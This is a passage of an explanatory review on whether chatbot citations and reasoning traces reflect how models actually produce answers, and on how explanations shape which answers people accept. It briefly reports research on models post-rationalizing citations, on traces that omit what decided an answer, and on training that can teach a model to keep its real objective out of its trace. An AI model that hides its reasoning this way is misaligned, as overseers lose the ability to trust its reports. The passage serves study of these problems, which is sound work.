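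### Existence, support and use

A perfect citation meets three conditions: the source exists, it supports the sentence, and the model used it to write the sentence. A reader can check the first by opening the link and the second by reading the page. Checking the third takes an experiment, such as removing the page from the prompt and seeing whether the sentence changes.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation meets all three conditions. But the model may instead answer from what it learned in training and cite the first document because it supports that answer. The researchers call this post-rationalization. The reader sees the same sentence and link in both cases, although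 in the second the document contributed nothing to the answer. A model that matches words superficially might even cite the nightlife document because it contains "Berlin".

A model can also use a page that doesn't support the sentence, for instance by misreading it. Wallat and colleagues would not call a citation to that page faithful, because their definition requires both support and causal influence. It seems better to assess support and influence separately, since an engineer tracing a mistake needs to find the page the model misread.

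### Calculating precision and recall

The two standard measures of support come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / sentences that make a claim about the world

citation precision = citations that count as support / all citations

A citation counts if the cited page supports the whole sentence. If no page does so alone but the cited pages do so together, each citation whose page supports part of the sentence also counts.

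Suppose the chatbot answers the warfarin question in four sentences, with links to three pages:

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages support | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin slows blood clotting. | 1, 2 | Page 1 supports all of it and page 2 none of it | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach and cause bleeding. | 2, 3 | Page 2 covers the irritation and page 3 the bleeding | Yes | 2 of 2 |
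| Taking both is risky, even for one day. | 3 | Page 3 covers the risk but not the one day | No | 0 of 1 |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer choice. | None | Nothing | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. The chatbot could raise recall by linking every sentence to every page it found, but precision would fall.

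Neither measure tests whether the answer is true. The advice about paracetamol may be correct, but it lowers recall because it has no link, and a page can fully support a sentence and still be wrong. The measures also don't show whether the model used the pages it cites. A model that wrote all four sentences from memory and then found matching pages could score 100% on both.

### Audits of links and support

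In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people judge the answers of four search chatbots to 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspect that some systems copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant text.

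AI systems still invent some of the links they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses that systems cited were fabricated. Between 5% and 18% didn't open, counting both fabricated addresses and pages that had once existed. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had the highest fabrication rates. Invented links are probably the easiest fault to fix, because software can test a link. When models could use such a tool to correct themselves, the share of dead links fell below 1%, although this depended on how well the model used it.

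Automated citation checks can also be wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws an earlier finding that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models pointed to no existing work, because a recheck showed that the figure came from errors in the audit.

Making sure that a real source supports the sentence is harder. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers and studies in answers from three models. Of the sources, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were the wrong source. A second AI judge put the share of wrong sources at 10.6%. The questions were unsolved research problems, so exact support may have been unusually hard to find.

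For more ordinary medical questions, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a tool called SourceCheckup, described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* They used it to check over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources from five models' answers to 1,200 questions. GPT-4 judged the pairs and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the project found that a valid link did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model had retrieved documents.

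Systems can differ greatly in how well their sources support their statements. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (August 2025) put 303 questions to nine search and research services. With GPT-5, 79.1% of citations supported their statements in deep research mode, compared with 31.4% in ordinary web search. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported was 12.5% in deep research mode and 58.9% in web search. The model had the same name in both modes, so the way a service searches and writes may matter as much as its model.

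The audit's most extreme result, that 97.5% of statements from Perplexity's research mode were unsupported, deserves some caution. The AI judge's verdicts correlated with people's at only 0.62 in a sample of 100. The researchers also couldn't read roughly 15% of the pages, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would have counted as unsupported.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, did better in an audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. The researchers split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had a model compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. They found that the pages supported 89.0% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. One overview, for example, described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its sources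 the spacecraft would only loop around it.

This test was more lenient than Liu and colleagues' measure of recall, because any page cited in the overview could support a claim, even if the link was beside a different sentence. It was stricter in that the researchers left out links to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which made up nearly 13% of the total and may have contained some of the missing support. The searches came from lists of trending topics, and about half concerned sport. Only 74 of the overviews were about health, so the 11% rate of unsupported claims is a poor guide to how often an answer about warfarin would go wrong.

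Xu and colleagues found that a site's credibility had little to do with whether its pages supported the claims, so readers still need to read the page even when the link is to a respected health service. The page may also not be the original source of the information. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an AI-text detector flagged as AI-generated about 16% of the sources that four AI search engines cited. If the detector is right, those links lead readers to more generated text, whose own origin may be unknown.

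### Moving a citation with four words

To detect post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues looked for citations that follow matching words. They tested Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to write answers with citations. The test had three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Researchers copy a few words from a cited statement into a different passage, leaving the original one in place.
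3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The copied words were often just a name, such as "Emperor penguin", so the altered passage added no new evidence for the statement. Yet when the model's answer repeated the original statement, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was random.

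The study had no control to show how often the model would have cited those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model:

rate due to the copied words = citation rate with the words − citation rate without them

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After the researchers added the copied words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the words it cited them every time, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. Without the control, a reader would wrongly attribute those citations to the copied words.

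For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the rate due to the copied words was 9% to 15% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles and 3% on a set that used other web pages. These rates are far below Wallat and colleagues' 57%, but the models, the copied words and the scoring all differed, so a single rate for chatbots in general would mean little.

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, adding four words to the prompt changed which passage the model cited. The model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode unrelated to the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

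This is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses its citations by matching words. It doesn't prove that the answer came from training, since the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right passage both times and only attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage did contain the words, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test can also miss post-rationalization, because a model that answered from memory and then reliably found the best matching page would pass.

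Developers can't expect training for correct answers to improve a model's citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. The study could reliably detect improvements in citation faithfulness of about 7 percentage points or more, and found none. One agent did 3 points worse on the web pages. The agents normally run their own searches, which the experiment didn't allow, so the result may not hold in ordinary use. A plausible explanation is that the rewards never depended on whether a citation pointed to the passage behind the sentence. Khan and Bhuyan suggest making the planting test part of training and penalising models whose citations follow the copied words.

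### Links and trust

People may trust an answer more because it has links, whether or not the links are relevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each. Participants saw answers with no links, one link or five, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. For some who saw links, the researchers replaced the relevant links with random ones from other participants' questions.

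Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with links more than answers without them, but five links raised trust no more than one. Even random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. The relevant links hadn't contributed to the answers either, because ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers put it into Google to find matching pages. So the extra trust can't have come from any real connection between the links and how the model produced the answer.

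Participants checked the links on only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. "Checking" meant moving the mouse over a link to see its address, so the share who would have read the page may be even lower. Participants who checked gave lower trust ratings, but checking may not have been the cause, since people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. When participants had checked random links, they rated the answers about the same as answers with no links (7.55 and 7.73). The ratings don't measure how often people accepted a wrong answer.

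There is less evidence about how often people open links in everyday use. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. The overviews did not make users more satisfied. Many people therefore seem to stop at the generated answer, but these figures don't measure what share open the links inside it.

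### How sixteen researchers checked answers

Academic researchers should be among the most careful readers of citations. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers think aloud as they used chatbots for their own work for half an hour. The participants didn't know at first that the study was about checking.

Participants checked most carefully when they were looking for literature to cite. When they wanted a quick explanation, they often put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this need may never arise. Participants who knew a subject noticed small discrepancies and followed them up, while those new to it often accepted the answer, even though they had more need to check.

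The appearance of citations also influenced participants. One was reassured by references in academic format ("I like the look of that"), but another had learned from experience that chatbots can invent such references. Chatbots often began by rephrasing the request and then listed sources with fitting titles. The researchers call the result an "illusion of relevance" because some of the sources did not support the claims. Participants could discover this only by reading the sources, and some first checked whether their own prompts had caused the problem.

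Checking was also hard work. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found the passage only after trying "mind perception" instead. Another asked three times for sources and received fabricated ones in academic format. A third rejected a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. Even a successful check could make someone less careful. After confirming one quotation, a participant accepted the next two without checking them.

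The study is small, and most participants used GPT-4o, now an old model. Thinking aloud also reveals deliberate decisions better than quick ones, so the researchers probably missed many cases where someone accepted a claim without considering whether to check it.

### When it matters that the model used the page

Citations are still among the most useful things a chatbot can provide. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a doctor says they use Perplexity because it gives sources they can check. If the health service's page clearly warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the patient has a good reason to follow the advice, even if the chatbot produced it from its training rather than from the page.

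The patient still has to judge whether the page fits their situation. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends considering a source's date, authority and the people it covers. Advice about ibuprofen for healthy adults could be accurate and match the chatbot's sentence word for word, yet be dangerous for someone on warfarin.

A page that supports a chatbot's answer is weaker evidence if the chatbot chose the page because it agreed with the answer. A reader who checks the citation finds the claim there but doesn't see the pages that disagree. This matters most for disputed questions, on which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that between 55% and 95% of deep research answers, depending on the service, presented only one side. Someone who checked every link in such an answer might find each statement supported and still come away with a distorted view.

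Whether the model used the page it cites matters more to the people who run a system. A hospital might connect a chatbot to its prescribing guideline and find that every answer cites it correctly. If the model is answering from its training instead, the citations will still look correct until the hospital revises the guideline, and then the chatbot may keep giving the old advice. The hospital could check for this beforehand by testing the chatbot on an altered copy of the guideline.

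## How readers misread the model's reasoning

Readers can check a citation against the cited page, but they have nothing to check a reasoning trace against, so they tend to read it as they would another person's explanation. When a colleague says "The road was closed, so I took the train", we assume that the closed road caused the choice. When a model writes "Warfarin slows clotting, so ibuprofen is risky", we naturally assume that the first half led the model to write the second.

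The reason a model gives before its advice can be a good one without having produced the advice. Readers easily forget this when the trace is well written, because it shows no gap where some other cause might have acted. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out that a chat window also presents the reply as one finished block of text, which hides that the model ran again for every token.

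### What users think the chatbot is doing

How people interpret an answer also depends on what they think produced it. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Eight compared the chatbot to a search engine and thought it collected and rephrased web pages or matched keywords to sites. One of them imagined it picking out "birth control" and "USA" from a question and cross-referencing them with websites. Four others thought it searched its own database. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites another user study in which people confused generating text with searching for it.

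These beliefs are partly right, since many chatbots do search the web. But someone who pictures only a search engine or a database overlooks what the model learned in training. They may assume that a person wrote every sentence about warfarin, and that the reasons in the answer are that person's. One participant trusted the chatbot because its text "reads like it comes from experts".

Ten of the 18 had made health decisions based on the answers, and four had not tried to verify them. Kaleva and colleagues chose a varied sample rather than a representative one, so the numbers don't show how common these beliefs are among users in general.

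Other users think of the chatbot as somewhat like a person. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that participants attributed this behaviour to human-like reasoning even when they knew the system was statistical. Experience seems to affect this. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which people with a computing background, or who used chatbots heavily, treated a nonsensical reply as an error, while novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord.

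### Picking the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a trace influenced later parts. They used 30 traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 school mathematics problems. To find out what each sentence depended on, they experimented on the models:

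1. They chose a target sentence in the trace and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving everything else in place.
2. They had the model write the target again. It always took the highest-scoring token, so the result could not differ by chance.
3. Another model rated how similar the new sentence was in meaning to the original. The deleted sentence counted as influential if the rating was 2 or lower out of 10, and as not influential if it was 8 or higher.

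In symbols, an earlier sentence c influences the target t if

M(question, trace before t) ≠ M(question, trace before t without c)

where M is the next sentence the model writes and ≠ means that the two differ in meaning. The researchers left out the sentence just before the target, because a model that has lost its last sentence simply writes it again.

They then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people, all with a university degree and English as their first language. Each question showed the problem, the trace up to the target, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which was influential. Participants had to pick the sentence whose removal would change the target, and they could see how the target would begin without that sentence. The best performers earned a bonus. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question.

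Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a science background or some familiarity with reasoning traces did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help. Participants' expectations of how well they would do didn't predict their scores. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only about 40% of the time.

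In one problem, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The target sentence in its reasoning was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that restated the problem's numbers, including the 60 metres, but deleting that sentence made no difference.

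### What deleting a sentence measures

Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people find in a trace differs fundamentally from the model's process. The sprint example suggests something narrower, because the problem also gives the length of each sprint, and the model could still read it there after the researchers deleted the restatement.

The same thing happened in a problem about sheep. The target was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." Most participants chose an earlier sentence which said that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The target requires that fact, but the trace repeated it just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. Redundancy doesn't fully explain the result, because the influential sentence, "Seattle has 20 sheep", also stated a fact that appeared elsewhere.

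The test can also count a change of wording as a change of reasoning. In a problem about a dance class, the model had to find 25% of 16 and wrote "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." When the researchers deleted "Let me calculate 25% of 16", the new sentence began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25". The model was evidently about to multiply 16 by 0.25, which also gives 4, yet the test counted the deleted sentence as influential. Because the model always took the highest-scoring token, a very small change in the scores could start a different sentence. For example, if "Each" scored 0.41 and "So" scored 0.40, almost any edit might reverse their order. Barez and colleagues add that deleting a sentence can leave a text that the model would never have written, and that this alone may change its behaviour.

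Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that participants could follow the reasoning, and the models solved all of them. But Jia and Mu had found that errors planted in traces for school mathematics seldom affect the answer, so the study tested people on the kind of trace that affects the answer least.

They also measured the effect on the next sentence rather than on the answer. In a problem about discounted glasses, the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" Most participants chose a sentence that calculated the discount, but the influential one was the opening "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight to stating the total cost. The trace had already worked out the correct total of $64, so deleting the opening removed apparent doubt but probably nothing that the answer depended on.

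Participants scored much higher on the questions from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on those from Qwen3 (20.9%). With only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual ones could account for much of this gap. But the Qwen3 score was below chance, which suggests that some wrong options drew participants away from the right one. This could happen if participants looked for the sentence with the relevant fact, while the model's next sentence depended on particular wording.

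The study is therefore good evidence that the sentence that best justifies a step is often not the one that triggered it. It is much weaker evidence that readers misjudge which facts an answer depends on. A more direct test of that second claim would use harder questions, change one fact wherever it appears, and ask readers to predict whether the final answer will change.

### Errors that readers miss

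Readers who can tell when a model's reasoning is bad may not need to know what caused each sentence. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a moral situation, a model's judgment of whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for that judgment. Some of the reasoning had no planted error, and the rest had one of three kinds: an omission (a missing necessary step), a contradiction, or a hallucination (an invented detail).

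Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the judgment and whether they would trust the system to make similar ones:

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

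These figures probably overstate how many people found the planted errors. About one in six people reported an error in clean reasoning, and nobody had to say what the error was. Reports of an error were only 24 percentage points more common for omissions than for clean reasoning, compared with 54 points for contradictions. Participants were also told to look for errors, which an ordinary user may not do.

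A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. If so, they were reading as people normally do, since everyday arguments leave out a lot.

An undisclosed influence is likely to be even harder to notice than the gap Park and colleagues made by removing a necessary step from the argument. If a friend's remark makes the chatbot more likely to allow ibuprofen, the trace can still contain a complete argument about low doses and short courses. Even a careful reader would then have no reason to suspect that the remark had any influence.

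Agreement with the model's judgment correlated strongly with trust (0.82). Some of this was almost inevitable, because someone who thinks a moral judgment is right has an obvious reason to trust the system with similar ones. Errors that readers don't notice seem to reduce trust very little. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who didn't gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean reasoning.

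People who agreed more with the judgment also reported errors somewhat less often (a correlation of −0.29). Agreement may make readers less careful, but the study can't establish this, and Park and colleagues don't claim it does. Everyone answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may instead have lowered their agreement.

Tone separately affected how often participants reported errors. The researchers added confident words such as "definitely" to some versions of the reasoning and hedges such as "perhaps" to others. An error was reported by 50.4% of participants with hedged wording and 40.5% with confident wording, though trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include responses to reasoning that had no errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

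Participants in this study could at least compare the model's judgment with their own moral opinion. The warfarin user has no opinion about drug interactions, and so can judge the answer only by its text.

Asking another AI model to check the reasoning only partly solves the problem. Six models that Park and colleagues tested found 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. When the prompt specifically asked about missing steps, the checker found 90% of the omissions, but it then also flagged half of the clean reasoning.

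### Researchers who rely on traces

AI researchers also treat traces as accounts of what a model did. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts, and had GPT-4o sort them by what they used traces for. In the most important cases, the sorting depended on whether any of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that traces don't reflect the model's computation.

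GPT-4o classified 217 papers as depending on traces. In 186 of them, a method depended on the trace, for example by using what a model had written to diagnose its mistakes. The other 31 relied on traces for safety, such as detecting deception or arguing that a system was fit to use. Another 152 papers presented traces to people as explanations but didn't base a method or safety argument on them. The share of papers that depended on traces was higher in medicine (14 of 35) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37), and it didn't decline over the period.

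The total of 217 may be much too high. Barez and colleagues classified a random 100 of the papers by hand and rejected 10 that GPT-4o had counted as dependent on traces. At its overall rate, GPT-4o would have counted about 22 papers in a sample of that size, so the rejections would cut the count by nearly half, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that it should have counted. In nine of the ten, the human reader found no claim about interpretability. Many of the disputed papers used traces in their methods, for instance as a training signal, without saying that the traces explained anything.

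The count also doesn't show that the researchers misread particular traces, since a method can depend on traces and still work. It doesn't represent everyone who studies how models work either. Among 276 papers whose main goal was interpretability, 165 didn't use chain of thought, and only 20 treated it as the explanation itself. Still, half of 217 would be a substantial number two years after Turpin and colleagues showed that traces can leave out what decided an answer.

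### People's accounts of their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, often give plausible but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

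Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in such cases work out a likely reason from general ideas about why people choose things, much as an outsider would, rather than observing what caused their choice. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 because explanations of addition in its training text usually do. In both cases, the explanation sounds right to listeners because it draws on ideas they share.

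The comparison fits explanations written after the answer better than it fits reasoning traces. The shoppers had already chosen when they gave their reasons, whereas a trace comes before the answer and can affect it even if the reasons it gives are invented.

Readers are also better at guessing what influenced a person than what influenced a model. Someone listening to a shopper explain a choice of stockings has made similar choices and has a fair idea of what usually influences people, even if the effect of the stockings' position is a surprise. That experience helps much less with a model, which might write a different next sentence because somebody deleted "Okay, let's see" from the preceding text.

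Barez and colleagues think it is fair to demand faithful explanations from models even though people don't always give them, for three reasons. First, in an important case, others can cross-examine a person using other evidence, such as documents, while many developers use models' traces without any such check. Second, training can teach a model to keep its real objective out of its trace, which doesn't normally happen to people. Third, researchers may examine a model's activations, whereas law and morality restrict how far anyone may probe a person's thoughts.

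The second reason is a little generous to people, who learn early to give acceptable reasons for what they do. The third is stronger, and it applies to experiments as well as activations. A researcher can rerun a model as often as necessary, with and without the friend's remark, but can't make a shopper choose again with the stockings in a different order and no memory of the first choice. We should expect more of models' explanations partly because we can test them much more thoroughly.

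Nisbett and Wilson's work concerns the person who gives an explanation, but people can also overestimate how well they understand something. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this *illusion of explanatory depth* in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices.

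Something similar may happen to people who use chatbots. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens to look at the intermediate layers of a language model. Some students became more confident that they could explain how such models produce text, but those who had been most confident beforehand became less confident. One student with a computing background wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work".

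Someone who discovers that they don't understand a zip can take one apart to see how it works, but nobody can yet do the same in full for a large language model. A clear trace may also make the illusion harder to notice, because a reader asked how the chatbot reached its answer can repeat the trace's steps. Repeating them doesn't expose the gap in the reader's understanding, as trying to explain a zip does. It might be exposed if the user predicts whether the advice about ibuprofen would change without the friend's remark, then asks again without it to check.

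## How explanations change which answers people accept

People can misunderstand how a chatbot reached its answer and still decide correctly whether to accept it. The warfarin user mainly needs to tell good advice from bad, and an explanation might help with that even if it describes the model's computation inaccurately. To test whether explanations help, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and record which answers they accept.

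### Two acceptance rates

Reliance means accepting an answer or acting on it, which is different from saying that one trusts it. Overreliance means accepting answers that are wrong. A good measure of reliance needs two numbers:

acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted / right answers shown

acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

Ideally, people would accept 100% of right answers and 0% of wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a careful user accepts 72 of the right ones (90%) and 5 of the wrong ones (25%). Someone who accepts everything has a rate of 100% for both. An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between the two rates. If both rates rise by the same amount, people have just become more willing to accept answers.

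The share of correct decisions depends on both rates and on how often the chatbot is right. The careful user decides correctly in 87 of the 100 cases, and the user who accepts everything in 80. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the user who accepts everything would decide correctly in 95% of cases, and the careful user, with the same two rates, in only about 89%.

Many studies instead ask people how much they trust a system or how helpful they find its explanations. For example, *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that ranks the data sources behind an AI agent's recommendation, and reports that 92% of 50 participants rated the ranking as helpful for understanding and trusting the recommendation. However, people could give the same rating while accepting more wrong recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*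 (Sun, 2026) measures usefulness by whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, and treats it as a separate quality from plausibility and faithfulness.

People don't always prefer the explanations that help them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted one error in some of the examples. The most popular format, chosen by 26%, presented a plan followed by the steps to carry it out. Participants located 57.1% of the planted errors in that format, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning.

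Participants most often picked a third format, which splits a problem into smaller ones, as the best for locating errors. With this format they found 90.5% of the errors, but they also reported errors in 20.8% of the correct examples, compared with 7.7% for plain steps. The difference in false alarms is weak evidence, because the 20.8% and 7.7% probably represent about five and two cases, respectively.

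### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both acceptance rates in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The reply came with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither. These are the shares of replies that participants accepted:

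| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This is because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more likely. The changes from row to row are therefore more informative than the percentages.

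Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, and conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when sources were shown, but they rated the justification for wrong answers higher. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it 3.90 with sources and 2.81 with the answer alone. Someone who saw only these ratings might have concluded that sources made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

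The sources were real and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one could often see that it contradicted a wrong answer. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who clicked on a source ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't. More than half of the participants (189) never clicked on a source. Sources would help less if the chatbot had copied its mistake from the page it cited. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even random links raised trust.

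Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to do so. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

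Users can also ask for more explanation, but this may not help much. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

### Users' confidence and the model's own

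A language model's scores contain information about how likely its answer is to be right, but the text of the answer may not convey it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen answer or, for short answers, to the statement that the answer was true. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

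One comparison concerned calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. The researchers sorted answers into bins by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |average confidence − share that were right|)

Suppose someone is 90% confident in half of the answers, but only 60% of those are right, and 60% confident in the other half, but only 50% of those are right. Their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. For all three models in the study, participants' calibration error was much larger than the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants were overconfident in the answers.

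The other comparison is closer to the two acceptance rates. The researchers calculated how likely a randomly chosen right answer was to have received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants, who had only the explanations to go on, scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but most of that information did not reach the participants.

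In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones, so an extra paragraph was enough to raise confidence.

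Two of the three models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are now very old, and the third was a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were wrong far more often than a current chatbot would be on ordinary questions. The size of the gap may have changed since, but there is less reason to think the length result has changed, because it concerns how people read.

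### Traces, summaries and one-sided explanations

Kim and colleagues tested explanations of the answer, not reasoning traces. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared traces with other explanations when people could not easily check the answer. The participants had finished high school and received mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

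Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Every correct judgment earned a bonus of 25 cents. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with R1's full reasoning trace.
- The answer with a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o mini.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, argued that the answer was correct.
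- The answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

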